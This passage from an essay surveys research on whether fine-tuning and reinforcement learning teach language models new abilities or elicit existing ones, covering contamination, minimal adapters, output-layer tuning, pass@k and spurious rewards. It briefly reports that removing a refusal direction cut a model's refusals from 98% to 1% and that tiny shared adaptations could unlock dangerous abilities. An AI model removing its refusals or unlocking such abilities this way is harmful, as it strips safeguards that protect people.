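Mid-training is a strong candidate, at least for mathematics. According to *OLMo-Detect*, OLMo 2's mid-training data included the GSM8K training problems in a 10.7-billion-token mathematics collection. Ettinger and colleagues' mid-training mix for Olmo 3 has a collection with the same name and size, so it probably contains the same problems.

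Post-training could also explain part of the collapse, because for both models it included data for both tests. SmolLM3's post-training data, for instance, has synthetic questions based on the GSM8K training set and exercises built on IFEval's rules. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and, to separate out the effect, repeated the comparison on translation and on e-SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Those comparisons also leave out the mid-trained checkpoint.

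Training on such data should lower the conditional complexity, because the measure doesn't count information already in the model's weights. Suppose a program contains 5 million bits of mathematics lessons. If the developer first trains the model on similar lessons, their effect is already in the weights and the program no longer has to include them, even though the total amount of teaching may be the same.

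The experiment that would settle this is fairly simple, since the Allen Institute has released every intermediate checkpoint of Olmo 3:

1. Take Olmo 3 7B after pretraining, after mid-training, after the long documents, and after each stage of post-training.
2. Build programs for every checkpoint with the same methods, training data and question format.
3. Compare how many bits each checkpoint needs for the same score, such as 60% on GSM8K, which the stage-one checkpoint can reach.
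4. Repeat this on tasks for which neither mid-training nor post-training included any practice data.

With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

| Bits for 60% at stage one | After mid-training | After post-training | What caused the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | Mid-training |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 5,000 | Post-training |
| 1,000,000 | 70,000 | 5,000 | Both, by a similar factor |

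If most of the fall came in mid-training, the cause could be the instructions and worked reasoning, the better general text, or the falling learning rate. One could test the first explanation by giving a second copy of the stage-one checkpoint the same amount of mid-training, with the same learning rate schedule, but without instructions, worked solutions or thinking traces. If this copy needed just as few bits, the demonstrations would not explain the fall.

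### How far to trust the numbers

The definition gives no cutoff for how short a program must be, and the measured lengths run from 499 bytes to 6.2 gigabytes. If a megabyte counts as short, the hypothesis is mostly confirmed, but with a cutoff of a kilobyte it holds only at lower scores. The choice matters less when comparing two checkpoints, because one can tell which needs fewer bits without a cutoff.

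A more serious limit is that the programs don't reach the scores of the finished models. SmolLM3 scores 82.8% on GSM8K after full training, but none of the programs raises its stage-one checkpoint above 58.4%, not even one that replaces every weight. In their plain-language summary, Vergara-Browne and colleagues say the results support the intuition that post-training "does not add much new information". That may be right for scores the stage-one checkpoint can reach, but they have no short program that closes the remaining gap of 24 points. Better training data might produce one, since the lengths are only upper bounds.

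The lengths also leave out Python's libraries, including the code that runs the model. In theory, switching to a different programming language or set of libraries changes every task's complexity by at most a fixed number of bits. But that number could easily be larger than 4,000, so the exact lengths of the shortest programs aren't very meaningful. The shortest script the researchers list is 2,080 bits, so code makes up at least 47% of the 4,358-bit program. The script for prompting appears to be 3,704 bits, so if that program used a prompt, the prompt itself took only about 80 bytes.

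The hypothesis also requires the tasks to be complex without a model, which is hard to show. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and each answer takes 10 bits to write down. A program could store the answer key in about 10,000 bits, plus some code to match answers to questions, and get full marks without doing any arithmetic. The definition rules this out by scoring programs on every problem that p can produce, but a real test has a fixed set of questions. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' programs learned from separate training data, so they weren't using an answer key. But the researchers concede that they can't estimate C(T, d), so they can't measure how much information the model contributes. The claim that school mathematics and translation are complex remains an assumption, though a very plausible one.

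The evidence comes from only three main tasks, all with answers that a program can grade. The original hypothesis was mostly about conversation, where a good answer is much harder to define. IFEval covers only a narrow part of conversation, since a reply can follow an instruction to avoid commas and still be useless.

### Even smaller changes

Other experiments suggest that the adapters, at least, could be much smaller. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) start with a LoRA-like adapter, fix nearly all of it in advance using the model's own weights and random matrices, and share the few numbers left to train across the whole model. Training 13 numbers with reinforcement learning on GSM8K raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on that benchmark from 76% to 91%. At 16 bits each, the 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, although the script would add to the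 program's length.

Supervised fine-tuning reached only 83% with the same 13 numbers, and Morris and colleagues estimate that it needs updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. They argue that a worked solution contains many details that don't matter, such as its exact wording, and nothing in the training data marks which parts to learn. A reward of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit, all of it about whether the answer was right. The experiment used 7,500 problems with 4 attempts each over 3 passes, so the rewards carried at most 90,000 bits in total. Vergara-Browne and colleagues trained their adapters on written solutions, so the bounds they got this way are probably loose.

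The 15-point gain needs careful interpretation because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already been post-trained. In another comparison, which took its starting score from a different group's tests, the same model rose from 88.2% to 91.8% with 13 trained numbers. Both comparisons started from the same weights, so at least part of the larger gain probably came from adjusting to the test's format. A mathematics version of Qwen2.5 rose from 65.5% to 86.0% with 392 trained numbers, and to 90.2% when every weight could change.

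Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same score. Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen may have seen similar problems during pretraining, though differences in architecture could also matter. If earlier exposure is the reason, the size of the update partly measures how well the developers had already prepared the model, as with the missing checkpoint.

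*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern across several model families. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of it took thousands or tens of thousands of weights.

### Whether few bits means little learning

A compressed training example contains a lot that has nothing to do with the task, such as the names and prices in a word problem. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, try to count only what a model learns that helps on new examples. They add up the model's loss on each answer just before it trains on that answer, then subtract what the final model would lose on the same number of new answers:

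EDL = (sum of losses before each update) − n × (final model's average loss on new examples)

As a made-up example, suppose a model trains on 1,000 answers. Each answer takes an average of 1.2 bits to encode when the model first sees it, and a new answer takes 1.0 bit after training. Storing the 1,000 answers takes 1,200 bits, but the excess description length is only 200 bits, because 1,000 answers would take 1,000 bits at the final rate. If the answers were random, storing them would still take many bits, but the excess would be about zero because there was nothing general to learn.

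Unlike task complexity, this quantity can be calculated from training logs and a test set, although it depends on the training method. It may also help supply the missing threshold. Donoway and colleagues argue that a model learns the format of an answer within the first few examples, so the information gained per example soon falls. If the model also has to learn a new ability with many parts, the information gained per example can rise again later. *Bits That Count* (2026) tests the measure on several model families and finds that bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. Running this test on a model's stage-one and mid-trained checkpoints would help show what mid-training taught it.

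A small amount of information can still make a large difference. Donoway and colleagues imagine a learner choosing between many possible rules. If there are 1,024 rules, an example that fits only one of them removes 10 bits of uncertainty and settles how the learner will answer every later question. They point out that "What is 2 + 2?" could reasonably be answered with "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem". One example is enough to show which kind of answer is wanted, but only if the model can already add.

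*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) applies a similar idea to single problems. A small model generates up to ten yes-or-no questions and uses a stronger model's replies to improve its answer. This closed 23–72% of the gap between the two models on easier benchmarks and 7–38% on harder ones. But the small model needs new replies for each problem, so ten bits don't adapt it to a whole task. A thousand problems would take up to 10,000 bits and require the stronger model each time.

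An adaptation that needs few bits can still change a model deeply or do harm. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked models whether German texts were written by people or by AI. Simple classifiers could tell the two apart from the models' internal activity, but the models' own answers often mistook one for the other. Adding 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to the fine-tuning data improved the answers for newspaper and textbook material but reversed them for chat messages. The labels amount to at most 2,000 bits, or 250 bytes, though the model also needed the texts. In two models with checkpoints from each stage of post-training, Laubrock traced the change in these judgements to supervised fine-tuning, and mainly to the early layers of the network, so the change wasn't limited to the last steps before the model writes its answer.

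A low number of bits can be a safety concern. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest using their measure to judge how much a model's release would help someone carry out a dangerous task. Donoway and colleagues note that people with little data or computing power may be able to bring out an ability the model already has. If 500 bytes are enough, one person can find them and share them with everyone else who has the weights.

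## What supervised fine-tuning changes besides style

Much of the evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis is about how helpful answers look to a judge. Critics have measured other things, such as how many mathematics problems a model solves, which facts it recalls and what happens inside the network. Most of their experiments start from Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral or PaLM 2 base models. The developers keep the training data secret, so outsiders can't tell whether these models had already seen instructions or worked solutions during mid-training. The exceptions are two studies that use OLMo 2, whose base models went through mid-training.

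### Scores that keep rising

Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral base models on up to 7,500 GSM8K problems. They did the same for coding, instruction following and questions that take two steps to answer. In each case the score P rose with the number of examples D roughly as a power law:

P = a · D^(1/b)

where a and b are constants fitted to each model and task. For mathematics, the fitted constants imply these scores:

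| Base model | 100 examples | 1,000 examples | 7,500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 10% | 15% | 22% |
| Mistral-7B | 21% | 33% | 49% |
| Llama-3-8B | 36% | 48% | 62% |

For Llama-3-8B, ten times as much data multiplies the mathematics score by about 1.35, but the coding score by only 1.10. The formula can't hold indefinitely, because it would put Llama-3-8B's mathematics score above 100% at about 280,000 examples. Within the range tested, though, the scores show no sign of the plateau that Zhou and colleagues found for helpfulness.

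The base model matters even more than the amount of data. Extrapolating the curves suggests that Llama-2-7B would need over 100,000 examples to match the score Llama-3-8B reaches with 100. This is consistent with the hypothesis that most of the ability comes from earlier training. But Llama 3 came out in 2024, when developers were already adding task data to pretraining, so its advantage may come partly from demonstrations in its pretraining data.

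Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the models' wrong answers by type of error to see what the models had learned from the extra examples. The training solutions split each problem into smaller questions, and an answer that didn't follow this pattern counted as a format error. A hundred examples removed most of the format errors, but mistakes in reasoning and arithmetic kept falling with more data, which is the study's best evidence that fine-tuning teaches more than format.

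The researchers also point out that the total number of mistakes tracks reasoning errors (r² = 0.98) more closely than format errors (0.93). That comparison adds little evidence because it covers only four amounts of training data. Most wrong answers to a math problem also contain a reasoning error, so the first correlation was bound to be high.

They then tuned Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and compared it with the same model tuned on 1,000 examples of the task itself. GPT-4o also judged which model's answers were better, with these results:

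| Training data | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K answers preferred | Two-step accuracy | Two-step answers preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA | 14.7% | 84.4% | 21% | 20% |
| Task examples | 46.5% | 0.24% | 36% | 57% |

On mathematics, the judge overwhelmingly preferred the model that got most of the answers wrong, apparently because that model wrote like a chatbot. This weakens the original evidence, which relied heavily on such preferences. Preferences aren't always misleading, though, since the judge favoured the more accurate model on the two-step questions.

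### Whether rising scores refute the hypothesis

Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that a score can keep rising with more data even if adaptation is superficial, because higher scores may take more bits to reach. They put their largest training set, for GSM8K, at about 30 million bits. SmolLM3 has 3 billion weights, so that is about a hundredth of a bit per weight.

I think this reply shows that fine-tuning doesn't necessarily teach a lot just because more data helps. But accepting it means giving up part of Zhou and colleagues' original claim, that a rather small set of examples is enough. In mathematics, a model fine-tuned on a thousand examples falls well short of the accuracy it could reach with more, and if the examples are of the wrong kind, it misses most of that accuracy.

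Neither side has shown whether the extra examples taught the models anything new. Raghavendra and colleagues didn't report how many of the problems the base models could solve when given many attempts, so fine-tuning may have only made the models more likely to give correct answers they could already produce. They also put no worked examples in the test prompts, and such examples might have brought out some of the same ability without fine-tuning.

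### Changing only the output layer

One can also try to separate style from substance by limiting which part of the network may change. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, allowed changes only to the output layer. A model's other layers turn the text so far, x, into a list of numbers f(x), and the output layer, a matrix W, turns that list into a score for every possible next token:

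scores = W · f(x)

The researchers trained an addition ΔW to the base model's output layer, keeping the rest of the model frozen, to match the chat version's next-token probabilities as closely as possible. They call whatever the base model gains this way "superficial knowledge" because the layers that relate words to one another stay the same.

Each cell in the table gives the scores of the base model, the base model with the new output layer, and the fully tuned model, in that order. The last column is the share of harmful requests whose answers got the worst possible harmfulness grade.

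| Base model | GSM8K | Truthful and informative answers | Most harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3.7 → 14.0 → 23.0% | 34 → 66 → 68% | 66 → 0 → 0% |
| Llama-2-13B | 6.6 → 22.6 → 32.4% | 23 → 55 → 71% | 80 → 0 → 0% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 22.4 → 27.7 → 44.0% | 33 → 64 → 75% | 92 → 12 → 6% |
| Qwen, 3B | 63.8 → 67.0 → 72.3% | 40 → 65 → 74% | 29 → 0 → 0% |

The new output layer accounts for nearly all of the improvement in safety and reduces toxic answers to zero in all four models. It recovers between two thirds and nearly all of the gain in truthfulness, but only between a quarter and about 60% of the gain in mathematics. The Qwen base model already solves most of the math problems, so full tuning has less to add. Earlier training on worked solutions could explain this, but so could a generally better base model.

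In one test problem, the model has to find the total cost of some pastries. Llama-2's base model adds up the prices per dozen without multiplying by the number of dozens bought. With the new output layer, it calculates the three costs correctly ($204, $160 and $330) but adds them up to $894. The chat model gets the right total, $694. Chen and colleagues take the addition error as a sign that calculation depends on deeper layers, but this is only one example.

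Another version works from the model's token scores instead of f(x), so it can be moved between models with the same vocabulary. The adjustment learned from the 7B chat model raised the 7B base model's score on GSM8K to 11.1% and the 13B base model's to 16.8%. The same adjustment produced a higher score with the stronger model, which fits the idea that it brings out ability the base model already has.

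Vergara-Browne and colleagues object to the definition because they see no reason to count only knowledge that a linear layer can extract as superficial. When they trained just the output layer of Olmo 3 7B on GSM8K, they got long programs and poor scores compared with their other methods.

The number of layers a change affects doesn't determine how many parameters it takes. Llama-2-7B's output layer alone has about 131 million parameters (32,000 rows of 4,096), whereas Morris and colleagues raised a Qwen model's GSM8K score by 15 points by training 13 parameters that act throughout the network. Chen and colleagues' results therefore show that the gain in mathematics involves earlier layers, but they don't show that it requires much new information.

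### Learning new facts

Fine-tuning a model on new facts is a more direct test of the claim that knowledge comes from pretraining. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) first tested which facts their base model, Google's PaLM 2-S, already knew. They asked it each question 170 times, using ten prompts, and called a fact unknown if the model never gave the right answer. About 36% of the facts were unknown. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized datasets with different shares of unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

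The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its test accuracy peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the training data, when it had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. By 50 passes it had learned everything, and its test accuracy had usually dropped. A simple equation fits the results well (R² = 0.86):

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

Here K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned, and U is the share made up of unknown facts that it has learned. If half the training facts are unknown, a model that has learned only the known half would score about 40.6%, and one that has learned both halves would score 36.4%.

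The damage was much worse when all the training facts were unknown. On test questions that the base model had reliably answered before fine-tuning, accuracy fell from 95.6% at the early peak to 55.8% after 50 passes. Gekhman and colleagues think the model was learning to give answers without relying on its existing knowledge. The effect also spread to kinds of questions that weren't in the training data. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a possible mechanism from earlier work, in which learning a new fact makes the words of its answer more probable even in unrelated contexts.

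Replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know" prevented most of the harm. When half of the training examples were unknown, the model trained with these replacements answered a little over half of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, both at the early peak and after 50 passes through the training data.

Gekhman and colleagues conclude that models get most of their knowledge from pretraining, but that fine-tuning teaches more than format. They compared two training sets in the same format. Training on facts that the base model always recalled gave a test accuracy of 40.5%, while training on facts that it recalled only some of the time gave 43.6%. The second set seems to have taught the model to retrieve facts that it knew less firmly. This is some evidence against the claim that fine-tuning teaches only format, but it is compatible with the claim that knowledge comes mostly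 from pretraining. The study covers a single model and very short answers, so the effects may differ in size for ordinary assistants.

Fine-tuning can still add facts, even if it does so slowly. Raghavendra and colleagues wrote questions about 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama-3-8B's training data ends. A direct question might ask who had Spotify's most streamed song of 2023 (Miley Cyrus), and the two-step version would ask who that artist's father is. They compared the base model with a version that they had first fine-tuned on 2,700 older questions to teach it to reason in steps. They gave each model the new facts either through further fine-tuning or in the prompt:

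| Model and question type | No new facts | Fine-tuned on the facts | Facts in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, direct | 8% | 65% | 49% |
| Base, two-step | 12% | 37% | 34% |
| Reasoning-tuned, direct | 32% | 81% | 86% |
| Reasoning-tuned, two-step | 27% | 55% | 71% |

The researchers conclude that training in reasoning helps a model learn new facts and use them. The evidence is stronger for using facts than for learning them. On two-step questions, fine-tuning on the facts raised the base model's score by 25 points and the reasoning-tuned model's by 28, so the reasoning-tuned model mostly kept the lead it already had. Putting the facts in the prompt raised the reasoning-tuned model's score by 44 points and the base model's by only 22.

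Some of that difference is probably readiness to answer questions. The base model missed half of the direct questions even when the prompt included the relevant event, so lack of knowledge can't explain those misses. Tuning it on LIMA's general examples raised its score on two-step questions with the facts in the prompt from 34% to 48%. That closes over a third of the gap to the reasoning-tuned model, and closing the rest seems to require training on the task.

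A hundred news events are also a tiny amount of knowledge compared with what a model learns from trillions of tokens. The result shows that fine-tuning can teach facts, but it doesn't contradict Zhou and colleagues, who said only that knowledge comes "almost entirely" from pretraining.

### What changes inside the network

If fine-tuning mostly changes style, it should leave a model's stored facts mostly unchanged. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li et al., 2025) tested this, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, by comparing each base model with a version that had only supervised fine-tuning and with the developer's final version.

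Researchers tested where a model stores a fact by giving it a false statement, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and asking whether it was true. They then replaced the activations at one word and one layer with those from the true statement about Paris. If the model now answered "true", that spot carried the relevant information. They repeated the test at every word and layer to make a map. For Llama, the maps of the base and tuned models had correlations of about 0.98 or higher. The researchers set weaker spots to zero before comparing the maps, which makes agreement easier, but the match is still close.

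Activations from the base model nearly always worked when the researchers inserted them into the tuned model, but activations from the tuned model often failed in the base model. So the tuned model can still use the base model's way of representing a fact, but it has also developed new representations that the base model can't use. This is more than one would expect from a change of style, though it doesn't mean the tuned model knows more facts.

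Du and colleagues also looked for directions in the activations that separate true statements from false ones. A classifier trained on the base model's activations worked about as well on the tuned models as one trained on their own activations, with differences of less than 4 percentage points. The base model's refusal direction didn't transfer as well. Removing it from the tuned Llama model cut refusals of harmful requests only from 98% to 95%, while removing the tuned model's own refusal direction cut them to 1%. Post-training seems to have preserved how the model represents truth and largely changed how it refuses. It also changes how confident models are, but the researchers couldn't explain why, since the neurons they suspected of causing the change were mostly the same before and after.

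*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong et al., 2026) examined how the changes are spread across layers in Mistral-7B-v0.1 and in OLMo 2 models from 1B to 32B. In the largest OLMo 2, the internal activity of the base and fine-tuned versions was almost identical through the first 56 of 64 layers, then diverged. The weights also changed most in the last layers. On its own, this looks like good evidence that fine-tuning mainly adjusts how the model words its answers.

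However, the layers that change most were not the most useful ones to train. In OLMo 2 7B, putting adapters in only the upper-middle layers gave a GSM8K score of 37.5%, compared with 28% for adapters in every layer. In the 1B model, putting them in only the last fifth of the layers gave 13.5%, compared with 19% for every layer. Consistent with this, *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (2025) found that, across many models, the amount of weight change about 60% of the way through the network was closely related to the change in accuracy.

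OLMo 2's mid-training data included the GSM8K training problems, so its base models' GSM8K scores after further training are surprisingly low. The best 32B result (32%) is also below the best 7B result. Either the fine-tuning or the scoring probably failed to capture much of the models' ability. The advantage of the middle layers was also only about 3 points in the 13B and 32B models. It's reasonable to conclude that improving at mathematics involves more than the last layers, as Chen and colleagues also found, but not to rely on the exact numbers.

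### An ability that tuning doesn't improve

The clearest case of tuning that changes only how a model expresses an ability is in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026). The paper tests models on short stories in which someone tidies a room and moves objects between containers, such as a key from a basket to a box. In the explicit test, the model must say in one word where the key is. The implicit test instead compares the probabilities the model gives to two continuations of the story, one in which the character picks up the key from the right place and one in which she picks it up from the wrong place.

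Post-training raised OLMo 2's explicit scores by up to 52.4 percentage points but didn't improve its implicit scores. In the 1B model, the implicit score fell from 88.5% to 78.0%. The base models could already follow the stories and mainly lacked the ability to answer questions about them. Tuning didn't fully fix this, since the tuned 1B model still scored only 55.3% on the explicit test, well below its base version's 88.5% on the implicit one.

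OLMo 2's base models went through mid-training on instructions, so this comparison can't show that they learned to track objects from raw text. But models can evidently learn this ability from raw text alone. The study also tested Pythia, an older model family with no mid-training stage, trained on about 300 billion tokens of mostly natural language. Pythia's 12B model scored 89.6% on the implicit test, and even the version with 410 million weights did about as well as people, who averaged 79.3%.

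The result may not extend to harder skills. The base models were already good at the implicit test, which left little room for improvement, and tracking a key's location in a room takes much less reasoning than solving a competition problem. OLMo 2's tuned models also went through preference tuning and reinforcement learning, so supervised fine-tuning alone may not explain the changes.

### Lambert's view of post-training as elicitation

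Nathan Lambert, who founded the Interconnects newsletter and used to lead post-training for the Olmo models, accepts much of this picture but rejects the hypothesis. In an essay there, he describes post-training as elicitation, meaning extracting and amplifying valuable behaviours the base model already has. He compares it to Formula 1, where teams start the season with a new chassis and engine and then find most of their speed by improving the aerodynamics. His example is OLMoE, an Allen Institute model whose average score rose from 35 to 48 between two releases while most of its pretraining stayed the same.

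Lambert calls the superficial alignment hypothesis another name for this theory, yet he also calls it wrong. He mainly objects to the word "superficial" and to the lesson people draw from LIMA. A few thousand examples can change a model's style and raise its scores on chat benchmarks, but he argues that these gains don't always carry over to harder tasks and that different data can affect performance far more. He doesn't dispute that the base model supplies most of the ability. Of the four readings of the hypothesis, he largely agrees with the one about reach and disagrees with those about format and small datasets.

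His reading by stage is harder to define because he counts mid-training as part of post-training. For a model like Olmo 3, billions of tokens of instructions and worked reasoning then count as post-training data. Elicitation therefore includes a stage that could easily teach the model new things, and comparing the released base model with the final model would miss that stage's effects.

Lambert acknowledges that models can learn new skills in post-training, but says it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new. He thinks it is often safer to assume that it appeared in the pretraining data. That may be a sensible rule for someone building a model, but it isn't evidence for elicitation, because when the training data is secret, the rule assumes that the skill came from pretraining without showing that it did.

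Lambert has a better argument, based on reinforcement learning. Developers once tried to teach mathematics by fine-tuning on huge sets of solutions, up to 14.3 million in one case, and most of the improvement came early. Reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems now gets much higher scores. Lambert reasons that if a model can improve that much without being shown millions of solutions, it probably had the ability already. But a model makes many attempts at each problem during reinforcement learning, so a few thousand problems can involve a great deal of practice. The small number of problems suggests that the ability was already there, but confirming this requires checking what the base model could solve before the training began.

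## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or brings out existing ones

Researchers test what a base model can already solve by letting it try each problem many times. They call the effect of reinforcement learning sharpening if it only makes correct answers more frequent on problems the base model already solved occasionally. They call it expansion if the trained model solves problems that the base model misses even in many attempts. Sharpening supports the reach-based reading of the hypothesis, and expansion counts against it.

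### Counting successes over many attempts

The usual measure, pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Drawing exactly k answers gives a noisy result. Researchers therefore draw a larger number n, count the correct ones c, and compute for each problem

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain no correct one. The score for a test is the average over its problems.

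Suppose a model gets 2 of 10 answers right. There are 252 ways to pick five of the ten, and 56 of them contain only wrong answers, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. Treating 20% as the true success rate would give 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, but unlike the first method, this underestimates pass@5 on average.

Lucky guesses can give a base model a high pass@k that overstates its ability. Answers in the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 tries. Too few samples can understate a model's ability, since a model that occasionally solves a problem can still miss it 1,024 times in a row and get a pass@k of zero.

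### The 2025 case for sharpening

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion weights and Llama-3.1-8B. The trained models were clearly better with one attempt per problem (k = 1), but the base models overtook them on every test as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On one test, the 32B base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. The pattern was the same for coding problems and mathematics with images, although most of those comparisons started from models that had already been fine-tuned.

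The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

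Accuracy on new problems nearly tripled, while the share the model could solve within 256 attempts fell by five percentage points. After step 150, most of the gain on the training problems didn't carry over to new ones. Six different reinforcement learning algorithms produced similar results.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 school mathematics problems that it rarely got right, and found at least one with sound reasoning for 24 of them. Among the hardest AIME problems, they could judge six, and five of those had a solution with sound reasoning. The base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems from 2024 at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of coding problems, where guessing is nearly useless, the trained model solved one problem that its starting model had missed,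 and missed four that its starting model had solved.

Supervised fine-tuning did better by this measure. A Qwen model fine-tuned on reasoning written by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 stayed well above its base model at every k. This fits Wang and Heckel's finding that a model of this kind kept its lead over the base model after both had the same preparation. It also counts against the common view that models learn to imitate through fine-tuning and discover new abilities through reinforcement learning.

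These results come from fairly short training runs on small models in 2025. Yue and colleagues found that sampling 32 attempts per problem during training instead of 8 slightly raised pass@k at high k. They left open whether a model given much more training would eventually beat the base model.

### Rewards that ignore the answer

If reinforcement learning mostly strengthens what a model already does, it might work even when the rewards carry no information. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tried this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and gained the following:

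| What earned a reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss brought the model to about 71%, close to the 69% that Liu, Chen and colleagues measured for the same model without training when they left out Qwen's chat template. Shao and colleagues found that a passage of meaningless placeholder text in the prompt also helped, and their follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports a 19.4% gain from one irrelevant prompt. So most of the gain from random rewards was available without training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that anyone who credits reinforcement learning with better reasoning should at least show that it beats giving the base model a few worked examples. Correct rewards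 took Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 78.5%, which leaves perhaps nine points that a better prompt doesn't obviously explain.

Rewards assigned by coin toss push every answer up as often as down on average. Shao and colleagues attribute the gains they still produce to clipping, a safety limit in GRPO. The algorithm divides a token's current probability by its probability when the model wrote the answer, and stops pushing once that ratio leaves a set range, typically 0.8 to 1.2. A token that started at 90% can't rise by a fifth, because that would take it past 100%, so clipping never stops an upward push, but it stops a downward push once the token falls below 72%. Over many random pushes, tokens that were already likely become more likely. When the researchers removed clipping, the consistent gain disappeared, and individual runs improved or worsened by chance.

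In this case, training strengthened the habit of writing Python. Before it, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code in 65% of its answers and made up the output, since it could not run the code. It got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28.0% of the answers without code. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to over 90%. Making the untrained model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points, but the same sentence cut Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%.

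Random and wrong rewards barely improved Llama and OLMo 2 models, and sometimes made them worse. OLMo2-7B never wrote code on these problems. Its fine-tuned version wrote code 98% of the time but was right only half as often with code as without, so writing code more often wouldn't have helped.

Shao and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5-Math saw many solutions with code before reinforcement learning began. Lambert, who worked on the study, points out in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* that the Math models are versions of Qwen2.5 trained further on mathematics, which makes this plausible. But OLMo 2 also had mid-training on mathematics, so mid-training alone isn't enough. It has to leave the model with a useful habit that the model doesn't yet use all the time.

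Other papers explain the gains differently. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) holds that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied a model's output is. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) describes a switch from reasoning to memorised answers, and *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to contamination, meaning test questions in the training data. Shao and colleagues' own results give memorisation some support. Random rewards added 10.2 points on the 2024 AIME. On the 2025 AIME, held after the models' training data cutoff, the rewards other than the one for correct answers added at most 4.5 points and sometimes nothing. The comparison is rough because each year's AIME has only 30 problems.

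In the February 2026 revision of their paper's summary, Shao and colleagues write that large gains from random rewards on Qwen models needn't reflect any real improvement in capability. With correct rewards, however, the model's use of code first rose and then fell as its solutions in ordinary language improved, which they take as a sign that it was learning something.

### Learning to combine skills

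To show expansion, one has to know what the model couldn't do beforehand, which is nearly impossible when its training data is secret. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, got around this by inventing 25 functions that change a string of characters, with names like func_15 that reveal nothing. For example, func_16 removes repeated letters and func_15 puts each character in quotation marks:

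- func_15(func_16("aab")) first gives "ab" and then "«a»«b»".
- func_16(func_15("aab")) first gives "«a»«a»«b»", and then leaves it alone because no two neighbouring characters match.

A model therefore has to apply the functions in the right order and keep track of the result in between.

The researchers taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct all 25 functions one at a time by rejection fine-tuning, in which they sampled answers from the model and fine-tuned it on the correct ones. From then on, the model saw only the functions' names. Next, they trained it with reinforcement learning on pairs such as f(g(x)), built from some of the functions, rewarding it only when the final string was correct. They tested it on combinations of the other functions.

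Reinforcement learning on pairs of functions raised accuracy on unseen combinations of three functions from about 5% to 30%, and on combinations of four from 1% to 15%. Reinforcement learning on single functions left both near zero. Rejection fine-tuning on the same pairs improved the three-function score by less than one percentage point, so seeing correct combinations wasn't enough. The skill also carried over to Countdown, a game of reaching a target number with arithmetic, in a model that knew the game's basic operations but had never practised combining them.

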